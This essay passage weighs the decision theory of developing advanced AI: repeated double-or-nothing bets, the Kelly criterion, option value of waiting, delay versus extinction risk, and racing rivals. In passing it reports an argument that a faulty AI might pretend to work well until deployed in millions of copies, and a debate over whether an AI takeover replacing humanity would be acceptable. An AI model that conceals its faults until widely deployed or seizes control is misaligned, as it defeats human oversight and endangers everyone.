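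Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Its owners become safer when they share the risks among more people. The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred tosses at $2 against $1, which together gain $50 on average, like the original toss, but almost never lose money. Anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough. But nobody can divide the risk of human extinction in this way, because every person bears all of it.

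### Doubling the Earth

The colleague's tosses all had the same stakes. A run of favourable gambles can be far more dangerous when the stakes grow with each win. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described such a game to Sam Bankman-Fried, who at the time ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. Each round has a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, with the copy placed elsewhere, and a 49% chance of making everything disappear.

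Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging gambles only by their average result. He was willing to play, but only if the new Earth was in a separate universe, because otherwise humans might have settled it eventually anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. Cowen then asked what would happen if he kept playing: "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied that the result might instead be "an enormously valuable existence".

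If one Earth is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the player either gains 1 or loses 1 in the first round. This is a symmetric gamble with better-than-even odds, and its expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, compared with 1 for declining. A winner who plays again would gain or lose two Earths at the same odds. Under Noosphere89's principle, the player should therefore accept every round.

| Rounds | Earths after winning every round | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
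|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | About a million | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

Over ten rounds, the expected number of Earths rises by 22%, while the chance of survival falls to one in 840. All of the expected value comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Better odds only slow the fall in the chance of survival. With a 70% chance of winning each round, the expected number of Earths after ten rounds is 29, but the chance that anything is left is only 2.8%.

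The St Petersburg paradox, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, involves a game with a similar structure. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. These outcomes add ½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4 and so on to the expected payout. Each adds 50 cents and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected payout is infinite. A person who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, although half of all games pay $1 and only one in 1,024 pays $1,024 or more.

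In both games, most of the expected value comes from rare, enormous prizes. Cowen's game is harsher because the player loses everything when the run ends, whereas a St Petersburg player keeps a prize. Cowen's game also has no best strategy, because planning one more round always raises the expected value, but a player who never stops is certain to end with nothing.

A defender of the bet can reply that this problem arises only with infinitely many rounds. Bankman-Fried said later in the interview that the mathematics works well as long as the numbers are finite. With a fixed number of rounds, the player gets what they chose, which is a small chance of something extremely good. A defender can also argue that people who refuse the bet may be imagining much too small a prize. To double the value of the world, a win has to add as much as everything humanity has now and could ever have in the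 future.

Playing all ten rounds can be clearly right. Suppose 1,024 patients will each die without a dose of a drug, their hospital has only one dose, and a supplier offers to gamble for doses on Cowen's terms. If the hospital gives its dose to a random patient, each patient has a one-in-1,024 chance of living. If it plays ten rounds, each has a one-in-840 chance, so they should all want it to play, like the drowning people in Carlsmith's example. But these patients have almost nothing to lose, whereas the people on Cowen's Earth would give up near-certain survival for the same one-in-840 chance, and the benefits would go mostly to new people on other planets. The two cases look alike only to someone who thinks that creating new people makes up for killing existing ones.

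A common reply to Bankman-Fried is that value has a ceiling, which would end the game, but perhaps not soon. If the best possible world is 100 times as good as ours, a player can still double our world's value six times, with a 1.8% chance of surviving all six rounds. Another reply is that a second Earth would add less value than the first, but Cowen could make the prize larger. To refuse even one round for any prize, including a million Earths, someone has to think that nothing could be more than 1.96 times as good as the world today.

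FTX collapsed later in 2022 and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year, but neither event is good evidence about the thought experiment. The repeated game doesn't refute the arithmetic of symmetric gambles, but equal stakes become harder to believe in with each round, because the prize must be worth as much as everything the player already has. The first gamble on advanced AI might conceivably offer that much, but a tenth would have to double a future already 512 times as good as ours.

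### How much of a fortune to stake

Cowen's player has to stake everything in every round. A gambler who can choose the size of the stake can profit from good odds without risking ruin, a loss that makes further gambles impossible. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives his rule for a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it. If the chance of winning is p, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their current wealth.

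To derive the rule, call the fraction f. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the share of wins will be close to p, so the average growth per round, measured in logarithms, is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Raising the stake slightly increases the first term at a rate of p/(1 + f) and reduces the second at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − f). Growth is fastest when these rates are equal:

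p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1.

A Kelly gambler stakes 2% of their wealth at Cowen's 51% chance of winning and 40% at the genetic upgrade's 70%. They never stake everything unless they are certain to win, because log(1 − f) falls without limit as f, the fraction staked, approaches 1. Wealth grows slowly when the odds are only slightly favourable, and at 51% it takes about 3,500 rounds to double.

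A gambler who stakes too much on each bet can lose money over time despite good odds, even if they always keep something back. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* gives the example of a fair coin that increases a person's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Average wealth rises by 5% with each toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who gets equal numbers of each becomes steadily poorer. The average rises only because a very few lucky people become extremely rich.

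Over ten rounds with a 70% chance of winning each, someone who stakes everything every time multiplies their wealth by 29 on average, but has a 97% chance of ending with nothing. Someone who follows the Kelly rule multiplies theirs by only 4.4 on average, but can never lose it all. In the typical case, with seven wins and three losses, the Kelly gambler ends with 2.3 times what they started with.

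Kelly gamblers can still lose most of their money. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which a Kelly gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% of the stake. The gambler finished ahead in 87% of the 1,000 trials and with more than 100 times their starting wealth in about one trial in six, but had only $18 left at the end of the worst trial.

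Samuelson objected to the rule in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). He accepted that a Kelly gambler is "virtually certain" to finish a long sequence of bets ahead of someone who uses a different strategy. But this doesn't make the rule best for someone who maximises expected utility, just as being virtually sure to win didn't justify the colleague's choice. The Kelly rule maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. The table shows what share of their wealth people with different utility functions should stake in each round of a double-or-nothing bet.

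| Chance of winning | Linear utility | Log utility (the Kelly rule) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 21% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

A person with linear utility should stake everything every time, as Bankman-Fried was willing to do with the Earth. He would say that he cares about the average and not the growth rate, so the Kelly rule can't prove him wrong. Ziemba, who defends the rule for practical investing, accepts that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory. Bernoulli used log utility to answer the St Petersburg paradox. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* notes that this is mathematically equivalent to using the long-run growth rate. With log utility, the St Petersburg game is worth only $2 to a player who has no other money.

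People with different utility functions prefer different strategies even when they play for many rounds. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. The share of wins will almost certainly be close to its average, but the rare cases in which it is not can have such large effects that they determine which strategy has the highest expected utility. These cases are unusually lucky ones for people who are only moderately risk averse and unusually unlucky ones for people who are more risk averse. The same analysis applies to a population that grows or shrinks at random, where extinction is the equivalent of losing everything. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to base their choices on such unlikely cases.

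Harwood suggests using the geometric average for moral decisions as well as financial ones. To calculate it, we raise the value of each outcome to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The rule works badly when extinction is possible, because if extinction is worth 0, any option with even a tiny chance of it has a geometric average of 0. A future without AI also carries some risk of extinction, so the rule, like maximin, gives no reason to prefer it.

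### Technologies as a series of bets

Scott Alexander's essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023) uses Kelly's idea to answer Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI with the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Those activists were sure they were saving the world, but Aaronson thinks they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and considers technology in general "a great bet". Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer all did serious harm, but society mostly recovered, and the benefits of other inventions far outweighed the losses.

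Alexander objects to the size of the stake. He calls pursuing a technology that could destroy the world "betting 100%", which a Kelly gambler never does. He imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each equally likely to go well or badly. The result would probably be a world where a few people have died in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If the ten technologies were like AI, with the same odds, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone would be dead.

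The contrast is clearer at more favourable odds. Suppose a society has wealth of 100 and tries a hundred independent technologies, each with a 60% chance of adding 1 and a 40% chance of taking away 1. On average it gains 20, and the chance that it finishes poorer than it started is only about 2%. A society that stakes everything on a single technology at the same odds has a 40% chance of ruin. Trying a hundred technologies is safer because the society can survive each failure and try the next one, and the gains usually outweigh the losses.

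A series of technologies can be dangerous even if each one is very likely to be safe. The table shows the chance that humanity survives a series in which every technology carries the same independent risk of extinction.

| Risk from each technology | Survival after 10 | Survival after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

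A 1% risk of losing everything may be worth taking once for a large enough benefit, but a society that keeps taking such risks will probably not last. This matters for AI if each new generation of more powerful systems is a fresh gamble, but less so if one success would make later systems safe.

Alexander's analogy has limits. Taken literally, the Kelly rule forbids any chance of losing everything, so it would have forbidden the first vaccination, which Alexander says had a minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody. He accepts that risk, and he also thinks a world in which nobody ever tries to build AI would be "pretty depressing". Whether to take a bet that stakes everything must therefore depend on the probability of disaster, and the Kelly rule doesn't specify how high that probability can be.

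Someone could also deny that AI is a single bet. Developers build many systems, starting with weak ones, and could slow down if those did damage. AI would then be more like a series of bets that people can stop making after early losses. Alexander answers that a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies, so the first failure anyone noticed could be too severe to recover from. The two sides disagree about whether early failures would be visible and survivable, and they can't settle that with a betting rule.

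Refusing AI doesn't end the series of gambles either. If humanity without AI faced ten other dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing extinction, its chance of surviving them all would be 60%. A single gamble on AI with a 30% risk of extinction would give it a 70% chance, provided success removed all the other dangers. This is a good argument for one large gamble, but it depends on what AI would do about those particular dangers, and the benefits of earlier inventions are no evidence about that.

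Past successes don't make an all-or-nothing gamble safer, though they may show that people tend to exaggerate the dangers of new technology, as Aaronson thinks they did with nuclear power. The benefits of vaccines and electricity could make up for the harm from leaded petrol because people were still alive to enjoy them. If AI caused extinction, those benefits would be lost too, so earlier successes increase what is at stake.

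The historical record also provides little evidence about the chance of extinction. Most past technologies could never have killed everyone, so even thousands of successes among them are weak evidence about one that could. And anyone who looks back will find that no technology has wiped out humanity, whether the risk was one in a billion or one in ten, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

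## What is gained by speeding AI up rather than waiting

If many other people are working on superintelligence, a researcher who takes a job at an AI company only makes it arrive a little sooner. The alternative to capabilities work is therefore usually a world that gets the same technology later.

This point underlies a commenter's objection to *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive*, that getting aligned AI a year sooner gains only a year. The commenter compares the choice to that of a patient whose disease may clear up by itself. Suppose the chance of recovery is 60% without treatment and 75% with it. The patient should weigh that difference against the time, money and side effects involved. It doesn't matter that 60% is more than half. A patient with a 95% chance of recovery should still take a harmless pill that raises it to 99%. If the chance is only 10%, the patient should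 still refuse a painful treatment that does nothing.

### Comparing now with later

Let a good future be worth V if people go ahead now, and let failure be worth 0. The chance of success is p now and q after a wait, and the wait costs a fraction d of the good future's value. Going ahead now is worth pV and waiting is worth q(1 − d)V, so going ahead is better only if

p > q(1 − d).

When p is 0.70 and q is 0.75, going ahead is the better choice only if the delay reduces the future's value by more than 1 − 0.70/0.75, or 6.7%.

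| Chance of success now | Chance after waiting | Going ahead is better if the delay costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 70% | 75% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 99% | 4.0% |

A chance of success above 50% is neither necessary nor sufficient for speeding AI up to be better than waiting. In the top row, the chance of success is low, but waiting doesn't improve it, so going ahead now is better if delay causes any loss. In the bottom row, success is almost certain, but waiting is still better unless it would lose at least 4% of the future's potential value.

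Building AI now can also be better than never building it but worse than building it later. In an earlier example, the future without AI was worth 100 and a good future with it 200. With a 70% chance of success, going ahead now is worth 140. If a delay raises the chance to 75% and reduces the future's value by 1%, waiting is worth 148.5. Noosphere89 claimed only that capabilities work is better than doing nothing, which is true here if doing nothing means AI never arrives. But for one researcher among thousands, doing nothing means AI arrives slightly later, so the value of doing nothing is closer to 148.5 than to 100.

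### What a delay costs

The commenter valued an earlier start at one extra year of flourishing, but even that gain isn't certain. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if every kind of progress came a year early. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 before advanced AI and 10 after it. If civilisation will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, getting AI a year sooner replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10, for a gain of 9.

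The result is different if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a later invention that destroys everyone, because the end then also comes a year sooner. People lose one ordinary year, a loss of 1, and get nothing in return. Economic models often leave out this possibility because progress in them continues forever. Forethought takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, but argues that nobody can tell whether advancing all progress is good without settling that question.

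*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what is lost by delay. Bostrom assumes that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers powered by the stars could run human minds. On these figures, settling space one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

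Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically hasten or delay technology by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that future, to reduce the risk of losing it by one percentage point. In the formula, d is about one in a billion for a year's delay, so it is worth waiting a year for almost any improvement in the odds.

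Another commenter in the 2023 thread made a similar calculation for a 20-year delay, supposing that the universe has 15 billion years left and that waiting would make unaligned AI one percentage point less likely. The net gain is 15 billion × 0.01 − 20 × 0.99, or about 150 million years of a good future. Because 20 years is such a small share of 15 billion, the delay would make up for the lost time even if it lowered the risk by only one in 750 million.

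Liron Shapira, who supports pausing AI development, tried to choose numbers that AI optimists would consider fair. He gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100. He values a future without superintelligence at 10¹⁸ dollars (a trillion lives worth $1 million each) and success by 2034 at roughly 10²⁶ dollars (the combined GDP of a trillion present-day Earths). He assumes success in 2100 would be worth 1% less. The expected value is then about 5.0 × 10²⁵ dollars for going ahead early and about 6.9 × 10²⁵ dollars for waiting.

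On the same figures, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be far better than never building superintelligence, because a good future with it is worth a hundred million times as much as the future without it. Someone can therefore think that AI is an excellent gamble and still think that rushing it is a mistake.

Shapira's result depends mostly on the assumption that waiting raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. With those odds, waiting is worse only if the delay reduces the future's value by more than about 29%. A commenter objected that Shapira gives his ordinary future no chance of collapsing. Allowing for collapse can change the conclusion, though Shapira doubted it would. If other dangers carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, the total risk over 66 years is about 28%. Together with the 1% he already subtracts, this cancels the advantage of waiting.

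These calculations all use the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist in the future. People alive today would lose far more than 1% from a wait until 2100, since most of them would die before then.

### Finding out first

Waiting can be valuable even if it does nothing to make AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Suppose AI is a gamble that gains or loses 1, and its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. The average chance is 0.55, so taking the gamble now is worth 2 × 0.55 − 1 = +0.1. If people can find out which chance is right before they choose, they will go ahead at 0.9, for an average gain of 0.8, and decline at 0.2, for no gain or loss. Since the two cases are equally likely, the option to gamble is worth +0.4 if they find out first.

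The information is worth 0.3, three times as much as the gamble itself. Economists call this option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can lead someone who isn't risk-averse to refuse a favourable gamble today, because they expect to face the same choice next year with a better idea of the odds.

Information is worth waiting for only if it is accurate enough to change the decision. If a test identifies the right figure 80% of the time, waiting for it is worth 0.26. If the test is right only 55% of the time, even a bad result leaves the chance of success above 50%, so people would go ahead anyway and the test is worthless. Someone who expects ten more years of debate to leave everyone's estimates unchanged therefore has no reason to wait for better information.

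Option value also depends on whether adoption can be reversed. If people could switch AI off after finding it harmful, they could learn by trying it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can move from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of having disastrous uses, and if it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology when the disaster arrives can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth between one and five times their output.

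Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. In the model, the 20% chance that it is unsafe falls to about 8% after 20 such years, and to 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and extend it to others as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

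If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential damage grows faster too. Faster growth also moves most of the benefits into the distant future, so a few years' delay now makes little difference to them. At their 4% discount rate, an income stream that grows by 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its first year's income, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times.

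The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so it is cautious only because of learning and irreversibility. But the figures of 40 and 60 years come from an illustration that uses invented damage values. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, although gradual adoption is still best. The technology keeps improving at the same rate while most sectors wait to adopt it, so the model supports slow deployment more directly than slow research.

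### When to stop waiting

McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying AI gives people more time to work on alignment, but also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, which an aligned superintelligence might remove. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is small.

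In 2021 Binder turned this trade-off into a rule. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI, and let q(t) be the chance that AI goes well if people build it after t years. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then succeeds is

e^(−ht) × q(t).

Waiting is better as long as the chance of success grows each year by a larger percentage than the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, if the chance of success is 70% now and would be 71.4% next year, it grows by 2%, so waiting is better unless other dangers carry a yearly risk above 2%.

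Binder considers a case in which the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%. People should then wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If it starts at 30%, that would take about 34 years and raise the overall chance of a good future from 70% to 96%. If other dangers carried a yearly risk of 1%, people should wait only 12 years and accept a 9% risk from AI. If waiting didn't make AI any safer, they should build it immediately.

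In this model, people should eventually build AI however dangerous it is, provided the other dangers never fade. A constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end, so even a 5% chance of escaping it is better than none. The rule counts only the chance of reaching a good future and treats all good futures as equal. To include what delay loses, one can add to h the share of the future's value lost with each year of waiting. This changes little if the good future lasts a billion years.

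The rule also shows how a country or company could reasonably take a gamble that is bad for humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction should, by its own standards, build AI once the risk is below 9%, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, that government might go ahead decades too soon.

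Economic growth can create dangers and also help people escape them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. Growth can bring inventions that protect people from that technology, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

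In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a period carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 18% if it lasts 20 years and about 10% if people get through it in ten. They note that acceleration can still raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself adds danger.

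This is probably the best argument that going faster could be safer, but it is about speeding up all technology. Capabilities work speeds up only AI, and may outpace the inventions that would protect people from it. A commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes a different criticism, which Carl Shulman made of an earlier model of this type. The model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world, balancing consumption against danger. If rival governments and companies each make their own decisions, growing richer won't necessarily make them more careful.

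### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, has written two Effective Altruism Forum posts against the longtermist case for delay. He divides that case into two steps and rejects both. The first is Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than faster progress. The second is the claim that delaying AI would reduce existential risk.

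#### Replacement by AI

Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument works for an asteroid, which might end all complex life on Earth and leave nothing to settle the stars. An AI takeover would be different because the AIs would survive and could build their own civilisation. Barnett agrees that it would be a disaster for the people it killed, but he thinks a utilitarian who doesn't discriminate between species has no obvious reason to prefer a future full of humans to one full of AIs. In his view, many people who want to delay AI rely on an unstated preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

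Suppose a future under AI control is worth a fraction b of a good human future, and waiting raises the chance of success from p to q. Ignoring what is lost through the delay itself, waiting adds (q − p)(1 − b) of the good future's value. If the chance rises by five percentage points and b is 0.9, waiting adds 0.5%, and 0.5% of a billion years is five million years. Bostrom's argument therefore fails only if the AIs' future is, on average, almost exactly as good as ours, or better. It would not be enough for AIs to have 99% as much moral value as humans.

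Barnett argues for something close to this. He says that an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than a human one, that there is little evidence either way, and that people should suspend judgement. One commenter replied that it is a strong claim to say the two futures have equal value, and that it needs its own evidence. Not knowing which future is better doesn't make their expected values equal, and with so much at stake, even a slight tendency in either direction would be enough to favour one over the other. If AIs were likely to be slightly better than humans at creating happiness, an impartial utilitarian would have a reason to welcome a takeover. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the long-term case for delay but gives little support to indifference.

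Critics also argued that the AI future is likely to be worse by human standards, because the next generation of humans will share our genes and much of our culture. They will therefore care about many of the same things we do, while an AI that had seized power might care about none of them. Barnett answered that future AIs won't be random minds, because people will train them on human data. He also asked whose values "our values" are, since living people disagree with one another and may disagree with their descendants.

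People can favour human survival without being utilitarians. The commenter who asked for evidence said they value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that killed everyone. Another argued that people have obligations to the next human generation, much as they have inherited obligations from earlier ones, and have no right to trade its influence away. Barnett accepts that such views are coherent, but he objects that people who hold them often present them as simple utilitarian arithmetic.

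#### Predicting the far future

Barnett argues in the second post that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Almost nobody would support a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits a billion years from now. Barnett thinks AI policy should likewise depend mainly on what it will do for people alive today, through better medicine and greater prosperity. For a delay to have astronomical value, it would have to put the world on a permanently better path, not just postpone an AI-controlled future that would come anyway.

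A supporter of delay can reply that some long-term predictions are easy. If every human is dead in 2050, there will be no human civilisation in the year 3000. A permanent takeover by AIs with bad goals would also have predictable long-term effects. So Barnett can't answer Bostrom just by pointing to the difficulty of prediction, and also needs his argument about replacement. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions may well become permanent this century, which is a reason to expect lasting effects. But a delay has a lasting effect only if it changes the chance or the nature of the takeover, so the dispute again depends on the value of q.

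Barnett also doubts that caution should be the default when the stakes are high. He sees no reason to think that Britain would have done better by industrialising slowly under strict controls, and points out that controls limit people's freedom. But the Industrial Revolution, like most past successes, is weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because too many people would die of disease and old age in the meantime. By Bostrom's reckoning, both delays are easily worth it. In practice, Barnett rarely has to make this trade-off, because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk.

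### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Barnett's evidence for that last claim comes from older technologies. Planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, not because anyone paused to think. Barnett thinks the same is happening with language models, which have become better at doing what users want as companies have released successive versions. If he is right, a pause would interrupt the process that makes AI safe.

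This argument is strongest for failures that people can see and survive, and Scott Alexander doubts that the first serious AI failure would be one of those. The argument also doesn't show that development should go faster. One commenter pointed out that people adapt more easily to a technology that arrives gradually. If society learns by using each generation of AI, a longer gap between generations gives it more time to notice problems before a more powerful one arrives.

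Another suggestion was to speed up medical AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose systems. Barnett thinks this would lose most of the benefits. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they needed industries that didn't yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to do much more for health than specialised tools, and thinks these workers are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

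Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study what a regulator should do when people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. Wider use is risky because people can't undo it, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects become visible only after enough time, however many people use the technology. The company in charge may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

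They prove that the regulator gets the best possible worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology can spread in each period and adjusting the cap as new evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that learns something alarming can still go more slowly, while the cap holds back one that cares too little about the harm, so the regulator does at least as well as it would by steering the technology alone. The result supports the learning from use that Barnett wants, but at a pace that keeps open the option of stopping, rather than an indefinite pause or a race. How low the cap should be depends on the evidence about the danger.

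Time can also help if researchers use it to find safety methods. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how productive that research would need to be. Gan considers a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Without any protection, its most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous each month as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. In the main scenario each halving takes at least 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

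Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator limits any delay to 12 more months because a rival might catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory would need more than 30 months to meet the safety limit and would miss the deadline. One policy that can meet both is to spend all the computing power on safety first and then follow the original development path. The laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year, so after waiting a year it needs an eighth of its capacity to follow that path instead of half, and it can spend much of the rest on safety.

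At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this policy works, Gan finds an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Given those odds, going ahead immediately would be better only if a delay of up to a year reduced the future's value by at least 73%. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only leaves people exposed to existing models for longer.

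Barnett and the supporters of a pause could settle much of their disagreement by measuring that productivity. For now, q is no better known than p. Someone who rejects acceleration because of Shapira's numbers is relying on his guess of 20 extra percentage points, just as Noosphere89 relied on a guess of 50–70%. But on the impersonal view, supporters of acceleration have more to prove, because their case fails if waiting helps even slightly. They have to show that waiting does no good at all, or that other dangers or rivals cancel the benefit.

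### Rivals who would not wait

A commenter in the 2023 thread proposed a 20-year delay, and another asked how anyone would agree on it. The second commenter compared it to a worldwide promise after the Second World War not to build nuclear weapons, arguing that every country would have agreed and then either broken the promise or kept it and faced armed neighbours. The first commenter conceded that such an agreement was equally absurd for AI and said the delay was only a thought experiment.

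Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not persuade rivals to hold back. A simplified version of the argument has two players, one of whom is certain to deploy AI. The chance of catastrophe is r whoever does it, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If there is no catastrophe, the player who deploys first gets W and the other gets F. The two positions are worth

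(1 − r)W − rD for the first, and (1 − r)F − rD for the second.

The difference is (1 − r)(W − F), which doesn't contain D. A player who expects the other to deploy anyway will therefore want to deploy first, whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Waiting has no ordinary option value here, because a player who waits still suffers if the other's gamble fails.

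The argument explains why people might race, but it doesn't show that the race is a good gamble. Suppose W is 10, F is 0, D is 1,000, and both players could wait a year while the risk falls from 30% to 20%. Each would be about 100 better off if both waited, although neither gains by waiting alone. The cancellation also requires that the other player would deploy at the same risk regardless. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of being first. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second matters less.

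Rivals may also limit how long a leader can delay without making all delay pointless. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, the leader could spend some months on safety work without losing its lead. But such estimates can go out of date quickly, and a leader that overestimates its lead may lose it.

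For a single researcher or company, holding back may have a tiny effect on the odds of success, but the loss from delay is tiny too. One month is about a ten-billionth of a billion-year future, so on the impersonal view even a very small improvement in the odds would justify a month's delay. Whether holding back raises or lowers the odds matters much more than the size of the change. If a careful company with a 70% chance of success (p) stops and a careless one with a 65% chance (q) takes its place, the careful company should have continued. But if the careful company's work makes every company hurry, continuing could lower the chance of success for all of them.

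## The gamble judged by the lives of people now alive

A month's delay loses almost nothing of value on the impersonal view. But more than five million people die in a month, and those deaths are most of the loss on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, the distant future matters only to the extent that someone now alive can enjoy it.

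Someone who counts only people now alive compares advanced AI with a world in which nearly all of them will be dead within a century, and many within a few decades, whereas someone who also counts future generations compares it with a civilisation that might last for ages without it. For people now alive, extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person, while a technology that stopped ageing could give them much more than that.

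The 2023 discussion of *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* includes the claim that a 20-year delay would cost the lives of 32% of people now living. That is about twice the real figure. Roughly 170,000 people die each day, or 1.24 billion over 20 years, which is 15.5% of a population of eight billion. The true share is probably a little higher because today's population will age, although the 1.24 billion includes some people born during the delay.

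The share of people who die during the wait affects whether waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of going well now, and success would save everyone still alive. If 32% of people died during the wait, even certain success afterwards would save only 68%, so waiting could never be worthwhile. If 15.5% died, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of success above about 83%.

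### Roulette and surgery

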